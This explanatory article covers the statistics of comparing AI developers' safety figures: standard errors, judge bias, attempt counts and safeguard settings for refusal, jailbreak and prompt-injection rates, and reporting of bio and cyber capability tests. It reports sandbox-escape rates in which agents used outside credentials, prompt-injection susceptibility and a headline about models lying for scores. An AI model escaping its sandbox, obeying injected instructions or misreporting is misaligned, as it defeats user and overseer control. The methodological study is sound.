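# Comparing safety metrics reported by different AI developers when there are few sources

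## What developers report and what a comparison assumes

Companies that build large AI models test them for unsafe behaviour before release and publish some of the results. Most of the published results are rates, such as how often a model complied with a harmful request, how often an attack got past its defences, or how many dangerous tasks it could complete. Customers, regulators and researchers want to compare these rates to learn which models are safer. But each company chooses its own prompts, settings and definition of failure, and usually tests only its own models. A comparison may also cover only two to nine companies, too few for many standard statistical tests to be informative.

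Developers report safety metrics mainly in system cards, documents in which they describe a model at release and report its tests. Some companies call them model cards or model reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages and covers topics including weapons-related risks, cyber capabilities, responses to harmful requests and behaviour as an autonomous agent. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and used outside testers for some. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities and on safeguards. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* turns system cards into trading cards and invites visitors to compare models and their safety evidence.

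### The main kinds of figure

The most familiar safety metrics measure how models respond to harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate", the share of test conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI built this test from difficult production cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Anthropic's nearest counterpart is the "harmless response rate". Claude Mythos Preview's overall rate on single requests was 97.84%, according to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of that model's card.

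Developers also report how well their models resist deliberate attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusal training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives GPT-6 Astra a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page. On OpenAI's internal test of these attacks, the defence rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

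Other figures describe how a model behaves as an agent. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

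On dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, a higher score indicates more potential for harm. Help Net Security describes another Anthropic test, in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities.

### The basic terms

A metric's *construct* is the property it is meant to measure, such as resistance to harmful requests. Two refusal rates can have different constructs. If a model refuses 97 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones, the 97% concerns safety and the 20% concerns needless caution.

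The *estimand* is the exact quantity that a reported figure estimates, including which prompts are used, how many attempts are made and what counts as failure. If 30 of 1,000 responses comply fully with a harmful request and another 50 comply in part, the failure rate is 3% when only full compliance counts and 8% when partial compliance counts too. The *judge*, which may be a person, a written rule or another AI model, determines which responses count as failures.

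A *source* is one organisation that produces a figure, whether a developer or an outside evaluator, and *k* is the number of sources. If OpenAI and Anthropic each report a rate and a government institute adds its own, *k* is 3.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in a figure that comes from testing a finite number of items. For a failure rate *p* on *n* independent prompts the formula is

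SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a 3% failure rate on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) = 0.0054, or 0.54 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors on either side, runs from roughly 1.9% to 4.1%. With 100 prompts, the standard error grows to 1.7 points. A developer needs four times as many prompts to halve the standard error.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but sets of safety prompts often contain many rewordings of the same request. If the 1,000 prompts were 100 requests in ten wordings each, and outcomes within each group of ten had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.9 points instead of 0.54.

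Applied to the sandbox test, with n set at 1,800, the simple formula gives these values:

| Model | Scenarios with use of outside credentials or files | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.41 |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.52 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 0.96 |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 1.15 |

The standard error of a difference between two independent figures is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the gap is 0.2 points and its standard error 0.59, so chance alone could easily produce it. Sonnet 5.5 sits 2.0 points above Mythos 5.2, about three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. (All the models presumably faced the same scenarios, in which case a scenario-by-scenario comparison would be sharper.)

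*Heterogeneity* is variation between sources beyond what their standard errors explain. If three sources report 2%, 5% and 9%, each with a standard error of half a percentage point, their standard deviation is about 3.5 points. Chance accounts for very little of that, so the *between-source standard deviation*, written τ, is also about 3.5 points. Cochran's Q, which tests for this extra variation, and I², which gives its share of the total variation, both recur in later cases.

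*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. If one model truly fails on 3% of prompts and another on 5%, a standard test at the 5% significance level has about a 63% chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 prompts per model. With 200 prompts each, the chance falls to about 17%.

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two figures are the same. Claiming that they agree requires an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would still count as practically the same, and it must be fixed in advance. The 95% interval for the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 runs from about 1.4 points in favour of Mythos to about 1 point in favour of Opus, which supports equivalence if the margin is 2 points but not if it is 1.

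### Model, method and chance

A reported figure is the sum of three parts:

reported figure = model's true level + method effect + chance error

Developer *i* reports yᵢ = θᵢ + δᵢ + εᵢ. The true level θ is the rate the model would show under one agreed way of measuring. The *method effect* δ is the shift caused by a developer's own prompts, settings and judge. The standard error describes only the typical size of ε.

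The same model can get different results when it is evaluated differently. On September 22 OpenAI revised Astra's published values on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where standing safety instructions precede the conversation, than through the programming interface without them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* on safety evaluations that small differences in prompts can yield large differences in scores.

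Judges also add a method effect. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, notes that a model acting as judge can systematically misclassify refusals and push results in one direction. Even a small bias can matter when failure rates are low. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a true failure rate of 3% becomes a reported rate of nearly 4%. That shift is almost twice the standard error on 1,000 prompts, and a larger test would not remove it.

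Suppose developer A reports a failure rate of 3% for its model and developer B reports 6% for its own, each on 1,000 prompts. The difference is statistically significant, at more than three standard errors, but it has several possible explanations. The methods could match and B's model could be twice as likely to fail. Both models could fail at 4.5%, with A's method understating the rate by 1.5 points and B's overstating it by 1.5. A's model could even be the worse of the two, at 7% against 4%, with method effects of −4 and +2 points. Nothing in the two published figures favours any of these explanations. In general, k developers who each test only their own model produce k figures, which depend on k true levels and k method effects. Adding any amount to a model's θ and subtracting it from its δ leaves the reported figure unchanged. Testing on more prompts reduces ε but does not help separate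 θ from δ.

Reported figures alone cannot show whether two developers' methods are comparable. A significant difference can reflect a real difference in safety between the models, and similar figures can hide one. For example, two developers could both report 3% for models with rates of 1% and 6% if their methods shifted the results by +2 and −3 percentage points.

Comparisons within one card are more reliable because, when a developer runs two of its models through the same test, δ is the same for both and cancels out of the difference. The cards mostly use their figures this way. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares that model's results with those of Opus 5 and describes a small fall on election integrity as within the margin of error.

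The subtraction works only if the method shifts both models by the same amount, and it may not. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts against past GPT models, and it says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. To check whether Astra's advantage generalises, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. The additive equation is a simplification in cases like this. It is also a simplification near zero, because a method cannot lower a true rate of 1% by 2 percentage points.

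Separating θ from δ across companies requires testing the same model by more than one method. A *reference model* is a fixed model that several sources test, so that differences in their results reveal method effects. Developers sometimes provide one incidentally when they include a competitor's model in a card. For example, OpenAI reported 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on one of its tests, and the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, pointed to the score that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 gives the same model. The blogger judged 99.8% far too high for a realistic test and complained that OpenAI does not describe exactly what it measures. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models by arrangement, which does more to separate model from method.

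### Three questions to ask of two figures

**Do the metrics measure the same thing?** Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, and Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox in 3.1% of Anthropic's scenarios. Both rates describe computer security failures in 2026 models, but the first measures how well a model resists people who want help with an attack, while the second measures how often an agent oversteps its limits to finish a task. No statistical test can rank the models from these two rates. ISED asks evaluators to state what they measure and why the metric suits the purpose, so that readers can judge *construct validity*, which is whether a metric measures what it claims to.

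OpenAI's safe completion rate and Anthropic's harmless response rate plausibly measure the same construct, but they may not be the same estimand. OpenAI runs its test of challenging prompts on the model alone, without the classifiers and other system-level protections used in deployment. Anthropic says that its tests of Opus 5 "include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise, but it contrasts this with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards at all. The word "safeguards" may therefore mean different things in the two system cards, and labeling one figure "without safeguards" and the other "with safeguards" could be misleading. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic ran its tests of coding and computer-use agents without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

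A product's name is not enough to identify what the evaluator tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has added strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A figure for "the model" could describe either product or neither. The number of attempts also matters, and it can greatly change a rate in red teaming, where testers play the attacker. One of OpenAI's tests counts a success only if the model withstands all n attack attempts.

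What a metric measures can change even within one company. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare scores from its earlier cards directly with new ones. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances, split one category and merged two others, as *Section 8* records. Opus 5.5 later had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, which Anthropic traced mainly to requests about illegal substances. A test set without the new category would have missed most of that drop.

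**Do the results differ by more than chance?** Of the three questions, this is the only one a statistical test can answer, and it is worth asking only about figures that have passed the other two. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A rival model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better.

Readers also need to know whether a developer's ± values are standard errors or confidence intervals. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported a harmless response rate for Claude Opus 4.1 of 98.45% (± 0.46%) with standard thinking and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking. If the ± values are standard errors, the gap of 0.61 points is about one standard error of the difference and is not statistically significant. If they are the half-widths of 95% intervals, the gap is about two standard errors and just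 reaches significance.

### Pass/fail scores and harm

Even when all three questions have satisfactory answers, readers can still learn little about harm from a comparison. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks against the standards of safety engineering, where risk combines how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. It found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) use pass/fail proportions as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks test risks their designers had already defined, and 68% use single isolated exchanges.

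The review covers benchmarks, most of them from research papers. System cards do better on some points. For example, OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for its jailbreak results. But nearly every figure quoted above is a pass/fail rate, so the criticism applies to them too.

The more serious finding for comparing developers is that safety scores may not be proportional to harm. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score, from 0.48 to 0.23 for example, may not halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has checked the scale against real outcomes. They also combine failure rates with estimates of how often users make each kind of request, and find that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

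In a hypothetical benchmark, half the prompts concern drugs and half concern weapons. Two models each fail on 3% of the whole set, but one fails only on drugs and the other only on weapons, so each fails on 6% of the prompts in its weak area. If drug requests appear in one real conversation in 1,000 and weapons requests in one in 10,000, the first model produces 60 failures per million conversations and the second produces 6. A pass/fail score doesn't measure severity, so it can't show whether the 6 weapons failures are worse than the 60 drug failures.

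## Attack success rates: when the same name covers different quantities

An attack success rate is the share of attacks on a model that a judge counts as successful. Researchers cite these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, and developers cite them to show that a new model improves on the last. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rates often do not support such conclusions. The Microsoft team draws on statistics and the social sciences, where researchers have long tried to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

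They begin with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the trial counted two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, nobody would accept it as proof that the new treatment is better, even with thousands of patients.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that a difference between the estimands would be evidence that one system is safer. *Measurement validity* means that each reported rate accurately measures its estimand.

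For an attack success rate, the estimand is the attack success probability:

α = P(the attacker obtains a truly undesirable response to a request from a given population, under given conditions).

A test can only approximate α. The tester uses a list of prompts in place of the population of requests and a judge in place of the true standard of success, and both substitutions can introduce errors.

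Two testers can meet both conditions with different procedures. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs separate English and French versions, but both can measure the same defined quantity. Tests that use the same procedure can still fail the conditions. If a developer trains its newest model on a benchmark's prompts, the benchmark no longer fairly compares that model with the previous one, even with the same prompts and judge.

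### One response against 392

The paper's main example comes from a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their new method and 0.31 for an established one. For the new method, they sampled 8 responses under each of 49 model settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. In effect, the 0.89 is the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded. For the established method, they judged a single response per request.

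If a request produces a harmful response 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one across 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two figures which method is more effective. A fairer comparison would have given the established method 392 tries as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeated sampling produces a harmful response without any attack. They took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 attack methods, sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts, although the judges in the two experiments were not identical.

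Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates do not show how safe current models are, but the same measurement error can occur with any model. Readers often cannot detect it because, as the paper's literature review found, many studies define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Reporting standards can require a definition, but correcting a rate afterwards usually requires a record of every attempt.

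### Converting between numbers of attempts

A reader can't convert a one-attempt success rate into a ten-attempt rate without knowing how the success probability varies across prompts. Suppose the average probability is 0.1. If every prompt has that same probability, an attacker with ten independent attempts succeeds on 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of prompts. But if one prompt in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, ten attempts succeed on only 10% of prompts.

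More generally, if p is a prompt's own success probability and attempts on it are independent, the rate for m attempts is

S(m) = average over prompts of [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ].

The average of p only limits S(m) to a range, from the average itself up to the value S(m) would have if p were the same for every prompt. With an average of 0.1 and ten attempts, S(10) can be anywhere from 10% to about 65%.

When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control how a model samples its words, the attack success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under most of them. The rate for at least one success in 49 responses changed much more, because the settings altered how successes were spread across prompts.

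Results for more recent models show how inaccurate the identical-prompt formula can be. The table takes its figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for the other models from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. All the figures come from prompt-injection benchmarks by Gray Swan, an AI security company.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, reported | Several attempts, if all prompts were alike |
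|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula slightly overestimates the success rate at ten attempts, but at 100 it predicts near-certain success, while the reported rate is 63%. The ratio between two models' rates also depends on the number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5 for one attempt and 10 times for fifteen. The conversion is even harder when attackers learn from their failures, because their later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

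### Errors in the requests and the judge

Even when two success rates estimate the same quantity, a test may include requests that are not harmful, so a model can get a high rate by answering reasonable questions. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and not violate it in two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

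The judge causes a different problem. Let α be the share of responses that are truly harmful. The judge correctly flags some fraction of these, the true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some fraction of the harmless responses, the false positive rate (FPR). Harmless responses make up 1 − α of the total, so the expected reported rate is

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Two equally safe models can therefore get different scores if the judge makes different errors on each. In the paper's example, both models have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply the following error rates:

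| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

With 1,000 prompts per model, the gap of 0.14 would be more than six standard errors. A significance test would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that model B is less safe. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since it is the same for both models.

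If testers know the error rates, they can reverse the formula:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 for both models. To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to check a sample of its decisions separately for each model, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the judge's performance for each model too. The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose a model has a reported failure rate of 3% on 1,000 prompts, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The corrected rate is about 2.2%. If the 1% FPR comes from a hand check of 500 harmless responses, the standard error grows from 0.54 to about 0.8 percentage points. For very low failure rates, the testers might have to check thousands of responses to make the correction very useful.

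Judges make different errors on different models. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two of their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also scored one attack with two judges, which ranked the models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge scored the attack as successful on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT scored it as successful on 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Judge error also affected the results when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

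### Prompt injection in two developers' system cards

Prompt-injection tests can avoid some of these errors, because a program can often check whether the agent carried out the hidden instruction. Anthropic uses such a program in its browser tests. The larger problem in comparing figures is that developers count different things.

In spring 2026 the differences were easy to see. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered a single kind of connection to outside tools, used attacks that OpenAI already knew, and gave a robustness score for which higher is better. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave attack success rates, for which lower is better, by attempt and by scenario. By September both companies were also publishing results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections,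 but their definitions still differed:

| Test | Attacks | What the figure counts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,130 fixed attacks | Any success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts | Off for Claude; possibly on for rivals |
| Anthropic, coding and computer use | Adaptive attacker | Share of attempts, and share of scenarios with any success in 200 attempts | Results for both off and on |
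| Anthropic, browser use | Attacks by professional red-teamers | Share of attempts, and share of scenarios with any success in 10 attempts | Results for both off and on |
| OpenAI, internal test | Automated attacker, GPT-Red | Average share of queries on which the model resists | Not stated with the result |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 fixed attacks | Any success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts | On for GPT-6 Astra |

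**Attempts and scenarios.** Without added safeguards and with extended thinking, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at similar rates per attempt in coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%), but at very different rates per scenario. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 coding scenarios (33%) and in 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios (7%), which accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts per scenario at these rates would have succeeded at least once in about two-thirds of the scenarios in both settings.

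The scenario rate is also imprecise because there are so few scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for 1 success in 14 scenarios is about 0.2% to 34%. The large number of attempts doesn't narrow it much, because attempts on the same scenario are not independent.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions, the share of attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 in coding fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 8 of 40 to 11 of 40. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer that published only one measure could report either an improvement or a decline from the same test. The choice of measure also had a large effect on an earlier computer-use result for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat gives as 17.8% for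 a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

**Safeguards on or off.** On the browser test with extended thinking, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts without added safeguards, affecting 11 of 129 scenarios. With "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of protections, none succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on that result. It applies to products that run with auto mode, while the 3.70% is more relevant to a company that builds its own browser agent on the model. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

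Safeguards make an even larger difference for other models. Browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. If Mythos 5 were tested with auto mode and Opus 5 without it, Mythos 5 would have the lower attack success rate, even though its rate without safeguards is eight times that of Opus 5.

Attack success rates depend partly on the strength of the attacker. A fixed set of attacks gives every model the same challenge, but Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. An adaptive attacker changes its approach in response to what the model does, so the result also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI tested GPT-Red and human red-teamers against the older GPT-5.1 on the same set of prompt-injection scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

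The choice of test can also change a ranking. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their average attack success rates on OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, the rates within 15 attempts are 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% respectively. Sol is therefore the least resistant of the three on OpenAI's test and the most resistant on Gray Swan's. The tests differ in both the attacks used and the number of attempts, and the published averages do not show which difference reversed the ranking.

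### One model in both cards

Anthropic's card directly compares models from different developers. Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the passage in which Anthropic says attacks are ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. In an earlier paragraph of the card, Anthropic explains that it tested Claude without added safeguards and tested rivals through their public endpoints, which may include some. That difference would, if anything, favour the rivals. Anthropic also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable, because the attacks came from a competition in which participants had targeted that model.

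Sol appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards, which makes it a reference model. OpenAI reports 27.0% for Sol within 15 attempts, 7 points more than in Anthropic's card. OpenAI's set of attacks was larger and included some from a later round of the competition. OpenAI also says its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. Chance in the choice of scenarios may have contributed to the gap. Anthropic's version of the benchmark has 28 scenarios, and if attacks on Sol succeeded nearly always in some and almost never in the rest, the standard error of a 20% average would be about 7.6 points.

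OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra. Sol's results can be used to adjust that figure for comparison with Opus 5's 2.0%, but the outcome depends on how the difference between the tests affects scores. If OpenAI's version adds 7 points to every model's rate, Astra would score about 1.5% on Anthropic's version, slightly better than Opus 5. If it multiplies every rate by 27.0/20.0, Astra would score about 6.3%, about three times Opus 5's rate. Multiplication is more plausible for rates near zero, but results from one reference model cannot confirm it. Adjusting with Sol also cannot correct for Astra having safeguards enabled when Opus 5 did not.

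Comparison is simpler when one organisation tests every developer's models, as Gray Swan now does in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. The rate for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

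A change in method that shifted results by 7 points, the size of the difference for Sol, could easily reverse the order of the two Gemini models, but it could not close a gap of 60 or 90 points. Even when one tester evaluates every model, the tester has to decide how to treat safeguards, since a closed model may come with protections that an open model lacks when a customer runs it directly.

### Tracking one developer's progress

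Developers could object that they mainly use these rates to see whether a new model is better than the last, and that an imperfect measure is good enough for that, because a method effect shared by both models cancels out. Judge error does not cancel completely. If the judge makes the same errors on both models, then

difference in expected rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in true rates.

A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% shrinks every difference in attack success rate by a fifth but doesn't change its direction. The objection therefore holds as long as the test conditions and the judge's error rates are the same for both models. It fails if the new model has learned to give safe responses in a new style that the judge misclassifies.

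Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 comes close to this case, since it ran both models on the same tests. With extended thinking and without safeguards, the attack success rate fell on all of them:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | about 3-fold |
| Coding, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.56% | about 13-fold |
| Computer use, per attempt | 7.14% | 0.54% | about 13-fold |
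| Browser use, per attempt | 31.5% | 3.70% | about 9-fold |

The agreement is good evidence that Opus 5 is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.8, but the size of the improvement is less certain. In the coding test, Anthropic trained the attacker against earlier models and then used it on the latest ones. If those earlier models included Opus 4.8 , the test would exaggerate the improvement, because the attacker was trained against Opus 4.8 but not Opus 5.

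OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models as well as to test them. From Sol to Astra, failures fell 18-fold on the internal GPT-Red test, while the rate on the outside Gray Swan benchmark fell about 3-fold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Some of the difference may come from the number of attempts, since ratios between models often shrink as attempts increase. But Astra may also have become better at resisting GPT-Red in particular than at resisting attackers in general. Both tests show progress, and the outside benchmark is the better guide to how much.

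These comparisons can continue only while the test remains in use. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models scored at or near the maximum, and OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests for the same reason. Anthropic ran both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the replacement benchmark, so readers can compare those two models. Readers cannot extend the trend further back by joining the old scores to the new ones unless Anthropic ran some of the same models on both benchmarks.

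## Dangerous-capability results in published model reports

Developers also test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. They use the results to decide on releases and safeguards, and a low score can serve as evidence that a model is safe to release. But a low score can also come from weak testing. If a developer gives its model few attempts, poor tools or badly written instructions, the results will understate what the model can do and make it look safer.

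Readers can find many of these method differences in the documents before running any statistical test. They can check which tasks the developer ran, how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. They can also check how human experts scored on the same tasks and whether the developer tested the version it released.

### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Their checklist has 28 questions, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. The questions cover the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and scored, how the developer tried to draw out the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with human performance,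 and the developer's conclusions. If publishing a detail could help an attacker, the developer can instead show it to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party.

STREAM grades the reporting, not the test itself, so a developer could meet every criterion with a thorough description of a bad test. The checklist is still useful for comparisons because many of its criteria require information that readers need to identify the estimand or calculate the chance error. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 states that a private test of bioweapons knowledge has 33 questions. A score near 50% on 33 questions has a standard error of about 8.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 17 points on either side.

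In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently. All three researchers then settled any disagreements and invited the companies to object.

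Of the 23 criteria Reed and colleagues tallied, 16 were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, but the reporting on any single test met far fewer. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one on long-form biological risk questions. None of the companies gave an example question, a full account of how it drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusions. Reed and colleagues chose companies with relatively detailed reports, so other companies' reports were probably less complete.

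Counting criteria doesn't show how much each omission matters for a comparison. Without an example question, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's 33-question test requires recalling facts or planning. But if a developer changes the format of a well-known test without explaining how that affects the score, readers may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### One virology test in several versions

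The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to solve problems in laboratory protocols. Reed and colleagues found it in all three reports, and a table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, lists it for xAI's Grok 4 as well. The developers used different versions:

| Model | Version of the test | Confidence interval | Human expert score |
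|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Early question set, choose one answer | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early question set, choose one answer | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | Choose every correct answer | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | Text-only questions | Not listed | Not listed |

Multiple-choice questions are much harder when a model must choose every correct answer instead of just one. OpenAI tested o3 and the earlier model o1 on virology questions in the easier format, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's result suggested that o3 was no better at virology than o1, while SecureBio's showed a clear improvement.

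The gap between the models grew from zero to nine points, so the method effect did not cancel out in this comparison within one developer's report. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may no longer have separated the models. The question set also changed slightly between the two versions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

The format also affects comparisons between models and people. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the experts had answered the harder version of the virology test, while Gemini answered the easier one, which favours Gemini.

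### Biology and cyber tests at different developers

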